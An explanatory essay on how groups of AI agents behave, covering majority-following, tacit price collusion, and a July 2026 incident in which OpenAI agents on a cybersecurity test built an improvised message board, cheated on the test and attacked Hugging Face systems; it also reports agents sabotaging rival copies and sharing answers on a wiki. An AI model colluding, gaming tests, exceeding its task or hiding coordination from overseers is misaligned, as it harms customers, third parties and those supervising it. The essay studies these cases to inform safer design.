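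Half the agents start with one meaningless label and half with another. At each step, one randomly picked agent sees a list of the other agents and the label each supports, then chooses which label to support. The agent has no memory and no reason to prefer either label. The prompt doesn't tell it to agree with anyone, though it describes the others as "your friends". Changing the wording made little difference to the more capable models.

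For nine of the ten models, one formula fits the choices well:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

P is the chance of choosing the first label, and m is that label's lead, the share of agents who support it minus the share who don't. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of agents support the first label, so m is 0.2. With β at 0.5, the next agent chooses that label with probability 55 per cent, which is less than its current share, so the lead shrinks. With β at 3, above the dividing line of β = 1, the probability is 77 per cent and the lead grows.

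Full agreement requires more than a growing lead. Even when everyone agrees (m = 1), each agent breaks away with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters on average at any time, which is less than one only when β is greater than ½ ln N. This threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. At β = 3, an agent breaks away about once in 400 choices, so 50 agents will usually be unanimous, but 1,000 will have two or three dissenters on average.

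Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force gets weaker as the list gets longer. It falls below the required level at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still well above that level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. A group larger than its model's limit could in theory still reach agreement by luck, but the expected wait grows exponentially with group size.

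The limit also rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. The correlation is based on a handful of models, and capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, so it doesn't identify the ability that matters. Miscounting the list apparently doesn't explain the different limits, because De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models on simple counting tasks. They also compare the limits with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. The comparison doesn't mean much, since people in such groups must maintain relationships and the agents only read a list.

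There is a very strong case here that all this was predictable. The formula is the one physicists use for the Curie–Weiss magnet, in which every atom tends to line up with the average of the others. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, cites the experiment as a case where theory and language-model simulations agree. Because β is a property of one agent, an experimenter could measure it without a group, by showing a single agent invented lists of 1,000 names. But the experimenter couldn't measure it on a list of ten names and assume that it stays the same for 1,000.

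Given this objection, the experiment still shows that capable models strongly follow a majority, but it no longer suggests that a group has acquired some new social ability. Öz also cautions that the experiment didn't test whether agents understood one another. The formula worked for meaningless labels once the researchers swapped the names at random to cancel small preferences. With "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula didn't fit even with swapping.

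Group size has opposite effects in the two experiments. Larger groups are less likely to agree when each agent sees everyone's choice, but more certain to settle on a particular word when each remembers only its last few partners. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of adding agents without knowing what each agent will see.

### Why sellers might not undercut one another

Unlike the choice between Q and M, the prices that agents set can harm people. Competition authorities have worried for years that pricing software could keep prices high without any human agreement.

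Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a standard market with two sellers. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units and earns (p₁ − 1)·q₁. The final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. If the sellers meet only once, theory predicts that both charge 1.47, the Nash price, at which neither gains by changing its own price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. The formula gives these profits per period:

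| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the moves are prices. Undercutting a rival that charges 1.92 earns an extra 7.4 in the first period. If the rival responds with a permanent price war at 1.47, the undercutter earns 11.5 less in every later period than if both had kept their prices high. A seller that expects this response does better to keep its price high, unless it values the next period's profit at less than about 39 per cent of the current one's. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high without any communication between the sellers.

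### What the language-model sellers did

In the main experiment, both sellers ran on GPT-4, and each run lasted 300 periods. Each seller saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, and wrote plans and insights that it could read in the next period. The sellers weren't told the demand formula or that their rival was a computer, and they could communicate only through prices.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first ended with a reminder not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive exploration and stated that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the Nash level under both. Under the second prompt, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, nearly halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The first prompt led to substantially higher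 prices, some above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

To see whether fear of a price war contributed, the researchers rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by an average of 0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The changes were small, but they show that the agents' written plans affected what they did.

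The evidence that agents actually punish price cuts is weaker. Under the profitability prompt, when a rival's price fell by 0.10, the agent's next price fell by about 0.01 on average. Even if the rival kept its price down permanently, the estimates imply a total response of only about 0.02. Under the demand formula, a seller that cut its price by 0.10 from the monopoly level and met this response would increase its profit from 33.8 to about 37. Punishment this mild couldn't deter a seller who understood it, though a real price war might be harsher than these averages suggest.

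When an agent with the profitability prompt faced one with the undercutting prompt, the undercutter charged less and earned more. This also suggests that the agents weren't in a collusive equilibrium, where undercutting shouldn't be profitable. They may have kept prices high because they predicted retaliation when there would have been little, or because they never found the profitable price cut. Customers overpay in either case, but the high prices might not last if one firm switched to a better pricing agent.

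### Do newer models do the same?

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so the problem had not yet gone away with better models.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) replicated the original design with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Under the profitability prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the Nash price. Agents that responded more to their rival's last price set lower prices, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-4. This casts some doubt on the idea that punishment keeps prices up.

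Garra then tried three remedies on the profitability prompt, measuring prices on an index that is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index was 0.57 without a remedy, 0.24 when the prompt warned that someone was monitoring the market, and 0.08 when a hidden penalty reduced the profits from persistent overpricing. Adding a third seller with random prices brought prices below the Nash level for the new market, though an extra competitor would lower prices among ordinary firms too. The ranking is tentative because each condition had only seven runs.

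Agents can avoid competing by dividing a market as well as by keeping prices high. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that chose quantities of several goods instead of prices, and divided the market between them without being told to.

### Was it the prompt, or the theory?

Prompt wording explains much of the agents' behaviour. In a further experiment by Fish and colleagues, two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents reminded that higher bids win more often. In the pricing game, two sentences in the prompt determined whether DeepSeek's prices were competitive. Whether language models overcharge therefore depends at least partly on their instructions. But the sentence "you should not take actions which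 undermine profitability" raised prices above the Nash level in all three models, though nobody would read it as an instruction to fix prices.

Game theory shows that patient sellers can sustain high prices, but competitive prices are also an equilibrium of the same repeated game, so the theory doesn't predict which will occur. One of its clearer predictions is that impatience makes collusion harder. When Fish and colleagues instructed the agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. This is weak evidence against the theory, because only a very impatient seller would find undercutting worthwhile in this market, and the instruction didn't specify how impatient to be.

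Testing GPT-4 alone did not reveal the problem. It found the best price in all three runs when it had the market to itself, which shows competence but not how it treats a rival. Asking the model directly was misleading, because ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it would not lead them to collude with other sellers. A better single-agent test would put the agent in a market with scripted rivals, some that match price cuts and some that don't, and record its responses. These responses would be the pricing equivalent of the table for the naming game, but they could not cover every case because the agent sees a hundred periods of prices.

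### Crime in a simulated town

Some developers have instead built worlds with as much going on as possible. *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, a September 2026 report by Live Science, describes Emergence World, a simulation platform from the AI company Emergence. Its agents share resources, interact in more than 40 virtual environments and receive live news and weather, in runs that last weeks or months. The agents went on crime sprees, which the developers attribute to their having enough time to develop distinct personalities and behaviours. The company argues that ordinary tests are more like exams than observations of real life.

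Long runs may reveal things that short ones miss, but explaining why agents turn to crime takes comparisons, not just a description of one town. Language models are trained on many stories about desperate people in simulated or isolated communities, so an agent may steal because its situation resembles one of those stories, even if it hasn't developed a personality over weeks. The designers also decide which crimes are possible and how scarce resources are. To separate these causes, they could place a fresh agent in the town on its last day, with the same surroundings but none of the history. If it turned to crime just as quickly, the weeks of interaction would explain little of the behaviour.

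## How isolated OpenAI agents organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found one another through a shared service that nobody had set up for communication. They turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They worked together to cheat on the test, which led about 700 of them to attack the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

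The fullest account of how the agents organised themselves is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises analysing the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time. In laboratory studies of groups, researchers decide who meets whom and what each agent can say. Nobody controlled those conditions here, so the case is more realistic but much harder to interpret.

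### From one request to a division of labour

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, because the software flaw it had to use couldn't produce the required result. It had also noticed that other agents were active, and it asked them for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Requests for help were common on the first evening. Over the whole period, Wijk and colleagues counted 19,261 questions and requests, and 37,386 messages that passed on information or ideas. Only 3,810 messages, about 5 per cent of those they could classify (excluding files), were explicitly about coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

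Some agents had exactly the same task as others and formed teams with these "exact duplicates". About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer called PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name) announced that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the work. PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of the work in turn.

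The agents seem to have been organised more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. PHASEONE[big], the best-known coordinator on the board, sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Its share started nearer 20 per cent and fell to about 5 per cent as other coordinators emerged. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent, but even 48 per cent would mean that most agents on the board never worked for PHASEONE[big].

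### Holds, vetoes and owners

The agents developed rules for working on things they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposed action. An owner was the agent responsible for a file or a piece of work.

In one case, a team relied on a file that only its owner, B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B didn't reply. Another member, D, had a tested backup but hesitated to use it, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It recalled that an agent in a similar position had waited for a set time before acting, so it announced a countdown. When nobody objected, D restored the file. B later thanked D.

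Agents could also veto an action on ethical grounds. One agent asked the board for permission to email a real person for access to some data. Another refused, calling it social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

At other times the rules had little effect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, got no answer, and went ahead. Another found its work overwritten despite its HOLD. A third accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. After that, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

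New conventions didn't always catch on at first. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently. About eight hours after that, another agent found a mailbox and deliberately copied the format.

### Pressure to take risks for the group

Some experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its task, but give the others useful information. PHASEONE[big] assigned long-running agents to recruit volunteers, mainly from agents with little budget left. One recruit promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it had already spoiled its chances, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should keep its promise. The recruit appears to have given in, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

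Many of the volunteers thought they had little to sacrifice, because they believed the test would disqualify any agent that had seen its answer by cheating. One agent with a very large budget agreed to end its run early because its "own utility maybe already near zero". An agent that still hoped to pass could decide differently. The agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the value of the information.

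The recruiter's message is some of the better evidence that these agents modelled one another, because the recruiter addressed one agent's situation and argued from what that agent stood to lose. However, agents often posted their budgets and whether they had seen the answer, so a recruiter could read much of this on the board instead of inferring it. Agents also made some poor inferences. The founder thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time as it had, apparently without realising that its own messages had inspired them. The agent that allowed 40 seconds for a veto misjudged how quickly the others could reply.

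### Why agents said they joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the test's automated scorer, or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
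| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Having an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Getting the target software reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Orders from coordinators therefore seem to have mattered less than a belief that the attack would be useful. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that accounts of the motive differ, and that Hugging Face's own analysis concluded the agents were seeking the test's solutions. The table is consistent with both motives, since most agents mentioned solutions as well as the scorer. *Deviant Machines* also quotes agents that refused to join because they considered the attack unethical.

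Most agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One justified it with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. They may have been following the majority, an effect measured in laboratories, but agents running on the same model could also have reached the same decision separately.

Their main reason rested on a mistaken belief, drawn from the paper describing ExploitGym, that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this. The founder passed the belief on to PHASEONE[big] along with its useful notes. Both spread through shared memory, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist.

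### How far to trust this picture

The investigators couldn't read millions of words of transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

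The messages themselves are firmer evidence. Anyone with access to the board could see that agents wrote HOLD and VETO, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts. It is much less clear whether the organisation worked. The agents never found the general method they wanted, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because of something outside their control, so nobody knows whether their arrangements would have lasted.

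### Impossible tasks, similar models or training?

Impossible tasks clearly played a part. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part, although a longer run gives an agent more time to come across the board.

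A shared goal helps explain why the agents were so generous. A method that could pass any task would have helped them all, and sharing a discovery took little effort. Cooperation was much easier here than in the social dilemmas where language models trained by self-play became greedy. Wijk and colleagues saw no clear attempts to free-ride and only a few explicit trades.

The agents were also very alike, as about 95 per cent ran on a single internal research model. Newcomers often understood terse messages that would have baffled an outsider. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because similar models working on similar tasks already shared much of the context. This similarity would also have made the agents easier for one another to predict, as with the copies at the poker table.

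But impossible tasks and identical models aren't enough for agents to organise themselves. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on groups of four copies of one model. Two of the copies were each given a different half of a sum, so neither could finish it alone. All four could store notes in a shared space, but the prompt presented it as part of each agent's own workspace, and nothing told them that other agents existed. In the original version of the experiment, at least one agent read another's note in all 40 valid runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, but in only 2 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 50 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

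Small details of the instructions mattered too. Agents running GPT-6 Astra used one another's notes in all 50 runs when the prompt told them to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only 1 of 50 when Abrahamsson and colleagues removed that sentence. A second team member rebuilt the experiment independently and got the same result. An agent could use a note in this way without realising that anyone else had written it, so the experiment reproduces only the simplest part of what happened in July. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) comes closer to the incident. It reports that one configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating there.

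Training may explain why these agents went so much further. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model. But OpenAI's own report supports the researcher's remark. OpenAI trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels to work together, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of practice with an official collaboration tool.

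Nobody built a component for the agents to organise themselves, and OpenAI didn't tell them to do it, although they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. But training had rewarded something close to it, which weakens the claim that the organisation arose without design. Agents had also been using improvised message boards since May. The July agents couldn't read the earlier messages, which OpenAI erased on 6 July, but the research model had trained while such a board was in use and may have learned the habit then.

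A direct test would compare two versions of the model that differ only in their collaboration training. The nearest published attempt, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), changed the prompt instead. Agents asked others for help much more often when the prompt told them that they had been trained to collaborate. The paper calls this crude evidence, since telling a model about its training isn't the same as training it. The behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's models. According to the law firm Steptoe, separate agents in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute also created a shared message board, and most of them ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5.

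### The wiki

A second case came to light in September 2026, though it had happened earlier. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts, mostly on a little-used German wiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were answering timed series of questions, and those further ahead left answers for others with the same task. The four researchers who found the board think this was a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They could see the agents' posts but not their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported five days later that agents had reached 12 more websites.

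The wiki's record shows what each agent could see when it wrote, so it allows a test that hasn't been done on the July board. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that agents mostly copied what they could see. A page that made up a fifth of the recent edits list had about a one in five chance of being the next existing page an agent chose. Agents built their usernames from pieces of recent usernames and worded their messages like those already on the page. Simple simulations based on copying reproduced how many agents gathered on each page and how often each piece of a name appeared.

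None of this requires an agent to model anyone else. Copying may also explain how some July conventions spread, such as the mailboxes, but it doesn't explain why the agents helped one another. The page simulation takes each agent's number of edits from the real record, so it starts with agents that have already decided to write.

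## What designers can specify, test and predict

A designer can plan for an agent that deals with the same few counterparts every week, which is a more ordinary case than the July incident. For example, a catering company's agent might buy vegetables every Monday from four suppliers, each with its own agent. The company chooses its agent's model, instructions and memory, and has some say in how the bargaining works. It doesn't control the suppliers' agents, which may run on any model.

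A company can write rules for its agent, design the setting so that it rewards good behaviour, or test how groups of agents behave. It will probably need all three, because each can backfire.

### Rules for the agent

A rule helps only if someone can tell from the records whether the agent has broken it. The company might start with these:

| Forbidden behaviour | What to look for in the records |
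|---|---|
| Inventing a rival's quote | A price that no supplier offered |
| Passing on a supplier's private quote | The same figure in a message to someone else |
| Fixing prices or sharing out orders with other buyers | Any message to another buyer's agent about either |
| Obeying a supplier's agent | An action that nobody at the company asked for, soon after a supplier did |
| Bargaining outside the logged channel | Contact with any other address |

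The agent may still decline to disclose its budget. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, likewise lets Claude decline to reveal things, though Claude should basically never lie to or deceive anyone it deals with.

The constitution has a short passage on negotiating with other AI agents. It calls the people whose instructions Claude should follow its principals, and an agent that bargains for someone else a "non-principal agent", even if that agent is another copy of Claude. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if the courtesy is mutual, but it doesn't have to follow the agent's instructions and can treat it with suspicion once it is clearly acting in bad faith. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. The constitution says this about negotiating with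 people, but Anthropic wants Claude to keep the same core values when the other side is an AI system.

The passage also covers subagents. If the purchasing agent sends one to each supplier, it becomes the subagents' principal, and whatever they send back counts as information, not orders. This protects the agent against a supplier who slips an instruction into a message. But a supplier's message might read "for your records, the weekly limit is now £2,000", and the agent might copy that into its notes. The following Monday, it would find the line in its own file with no sign of where it came from. The company should therefore have the harness label every note with its source.

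Claude’s constitution covers communication between agents only briefly, and Anthropic expects to add more detailed guidance. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, overstates the gap when it says the constitution "doesn't really consider" such communication.

The company also has to decide how much to leave to the agent's judgement. The constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. It makes an exception where the lack of a firm commitment would give others a reason to manipulate the model. In bargaining, for example, a supplier's agent can try to talk a flexible buyer into paying more, but it gains nothing by arguing with a buyer whose price ceiling is fixed. If they bargain every week, though, suppliers can learn the ceiling. If the agent accepts any price up to £1,100 and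 refuses anything higher, a supplier that remembers this will soon quote £1,099.

Another rule forbids Claude to collude with other AIs, including its own copies, in unsafe behaviour. The unsafe behaviours Askell and Carlsmith list mostly involve evading human control, so the rule doesn't clearly cover two agents that settle on a high price. The company would have to add a rule against that itself.

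In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of model behaviour. The new version groups its guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A new subsection explains how models should use memories and past conversations to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That would help the purchasing agent remember that the chef dislikes frozen peas, but using memories of how a supplier's agent bargains is a different problem. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new version also asks models to remain correctable and not to get around monitoring or shutdown.

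OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick). Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Dealings between agents raise many hard cases, such as whether the purchasing agent should correct a supplier that has undercharged by mistake. Being considerate favors correcting the error, but the agent doesn't represent the supplier's interests, which favors saying nothing.

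### How far good character carries over

The best argument for specifying the agent is that it keeps its training in every market, including untested ones. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic found that training a model on dilemmas resembling one of its tests reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs did improve the model's behaviour, although this material looked nothing like the tests.

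Conflict with other agents is a harder test. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert a shared Python program into a different language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Agents locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its program as a competitor's.

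This suggests a weakness in the rule about courtesy. Claude may be suspicious of an agent that is clearly adversarial, so the rule works only if Claude can recognise one. Here the agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. A purchasing agent could likewise mistake a supplier's late replies for hostility when the supplier's system is slow.

The outcome of these conflicts varied greatly by model. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. A truce isn't always what the agents' owners would want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. If the purchasing agent made peace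 with its suppliers on similar terms, the catering company would bear the cost.

Telling agents how to organise themselves can also have little effect. Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a fantasy game. One prompt told them to form teams, another named the teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive. All the games were bad, and the choice of prompt made little difference.

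### Arranging the setting

A company can change the situation an agent works in instead of trying to make the agent good in every situation. OpenAI's tools for running several agents already do some of this. Its developer documentation describes an arrangement in which a main agent creates subagents, which can exchange messages and wait for one another, and only the main agent combines their results. A developer who uses this arrangement decides which agents report to which before any of them act.

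The purchasing agent's settings might look like this:

| Setting | Company's choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who meets whom | The same four suppliers, plus a new one every quarter | Long relationships make it easier to settle on high prices |
| What carries over | A delivery record, and the agent's notes | Old notes mislead |
| Identity | Verified names | A bad start follows a supplier for months |
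| Channel | Sealed quotes on a logged platform | Suppliers don't learn that a rival has undercut them |
| Reward | Price and quality against an outside benchmark | The benchmark may be wrong |
| Sanction | A supplier that sends bad produce loses orders for six weeks | An honest mistake costs as much as cheating |

Memory and reputation are hard to separate. Suppose the company erases the agent's memory every Monday to stop old grudges from building up. A supplier normally earns £20 a week from the company and can save £60 once by sending poor produce. If the agent forgets, cheating pays every time. If it remembers and withholds orders for two weeks, the supplier loses £40 but still comes out ahead. If it withholds them for four weeks, the supplier loses £80, so cheating no longer pays.

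That assumes the company catches every bad delivery. If it catches half, a four-week ban costs the supplier only £40 on average. The supplier would break even by cheating under the six-week ban in the table, so the ban has to last longer than six weeks to deter cheating. The supplier's agent must also predict the ban and give weight to future weeks.

A very long record has drawbacks too, since longer histories often made language models cooperate less in the experiments described earlier. As a compromise, the company can have the harness keep the delivery record, which preserves reputation, and let the agent's own impressions expire after a month or two.

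Labelling partners during training removed cooperation in Weis and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason to be careful about labels in training. The result only weakly supports making suppliers anonymous, because a supplier's name reveals far less than those labels did, and suppliers can't have reputations without names.

### Closing the private channel

Preventing suppliers' agents from talking to one another may not stop them from fixing prices. Anthropic tested this in a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

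Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Sellers with the same costs would also match in a fully competitive market, but at a price close to cost, so a better measure is how far the price stays above cost. Still, tacit collusion requires sellers to see and respond to each other's price cuts, and a public board lets them do so immediately, so the company in the example asks for sealed quotes.

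Splitting up information can also lead a group of agents to the wrong choice. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and each agent also had facts of its own. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running on other models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The researchers designed these cases to mislead, so the rates would be better in ordinary decisions. But a company that assigns a separate subagent to each supplier should make sure the subagents report everything relevant, including facts that seem to contradict the others.

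### Deals that pay both agents

A reward can look sensible for each agent and still produce a bad result when the two deal with each other. Suppose the catering company scores its agent on the discount it gets from the opening quote. A supplier that used to ask £1,050 and get it can ask £1,150 and then come down by £100. The purchasing agent's score goes up, the supplier still gets £1,050, and the company saves nothing. If higher opening quotes lead to quicker deals, both agents can fall into this pattern by repeating what worked, without ever discussing it.

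*OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization* (Garicano, 2026) argues that aligning agents one at a time has a general problem, which is that a group can undo the incentives given to its members. Garicano cites a 1939 study of men who wired telephone equipment and were paid by the piece. They had agreed among themselves on a fair day's output, and anyone who worked much faster or slower risked a punch in the arm. The agreement cancelled the incentive to produce more that the pay scheme gave each man. Garicano wants developers to ask whether any group of agents could make a deal that suits them better than following the rules. Economists call a scheme that leaves no such deal "collusion-proof".

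The purchasing agent and its four suppliers can form 26 groups of two or more. A designer could check each group for obvious deals, and would find the inflated quote early. Scoring the agent against an outside price for vegetables removes that deal, unless the suppliers also influence that price.

Garicano thinks that agents which can try thousands of paths in seconds are virtually certain to find any deal that exists, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The GPT-4 sellers described earlier apparently overlooked a price cut that would have earned them more, and the agents in July 2026 never found the general method they were looking for. It is still sensible for designers to assume that agents will find any deal that exists, because next year's agents may easily find a loophole that today's miss.

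Human markets also have ways of handling deals that go wrong, but agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", as Anthropic puts it. The delivery record gives the suppliers' agents a reputation, and a named person at the company can rule on disputes. Shared rules may matter most when agents are alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to share a system for running jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on a protocol, but whether that works depends on the model and its instructions.

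### A measure of adaptation

The company can test whether the purchasing agent adapts to its suppliers by having it bargain with programs whose habits are known. Two such programs, a flexible supplier and a firm one, both open at £1,050. If the agent refuses, the flexible supplier drops to £1,000. The firm supplier withdraws, and the company has to buy elsewhere that week for £1,130.

| Policy | Flexible supplier | Firm supplier | Average |
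|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | £1,050 | £1,050 | £1,050 |
| Always refuse | £1,000 | £1,130 | £1,065 |
| Refuse only the flexible one | £1,000 | £1,050 | £1,025 |

An agent that treats both alike can't do better than £1,050. The most it could save by telling them apart is £25, so a natural score is

adaptation = (1,050 − average price paid) / 25

An agent scores 1 if it always makes the right choice and 0 if it does no better than the best single policy. A negative score means it earns less by trying to adapt than it would with that policy. Even a good agent will score slightly below 1, because it has to refuse once to find out which supplier is which. If it refuses both suppliers in the first week and then chooses correctly, it averages £1,027 over 20 weeks and scores 0.92.

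The company should then swap the two programs without warning. An agent that relies on its notes will refuse the supplier that has just become firm, pay £1,130, and correct that note. But it will keep accepting £1,050 from the other supplier, so it won't find out that this supplier now gives way. Its score stays at 0 until it refuses again. With 20 weeks left, one more refusal is worthwhile if the chance that the supplier has become flexible is above about 7 per cent, because the agent risks £80 once to gain £50 a week.

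A high score shows only that the agent responds to these two habits. An agent could score well by lying, so the company also has to check the same sessions against its list of forbidden behaviours.

### How many groups are there to test?

Scripted suppliers make the results easy to score, but real suppliers will use language models, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Seven models give 28 possible pairs and 462 possible groups of five, because several agents can run on the same model. Even if the company has already chosen its own agent's model, the four suppliers can use any of 210 combinations.

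Each combination needs many sessions. If a forbidden behaviour occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Clean sessions | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Each session should cover a whole relationship, say 20 Mondays, because each week's bargaining affects the next. Testing all 210 combinations 300 times takes 63,000 sessions, or about 5 million negotiations. Even then, if the true rate were 1 per cent in every combination, about ten of the 210 would show no cases in their 300 sessions by chance.

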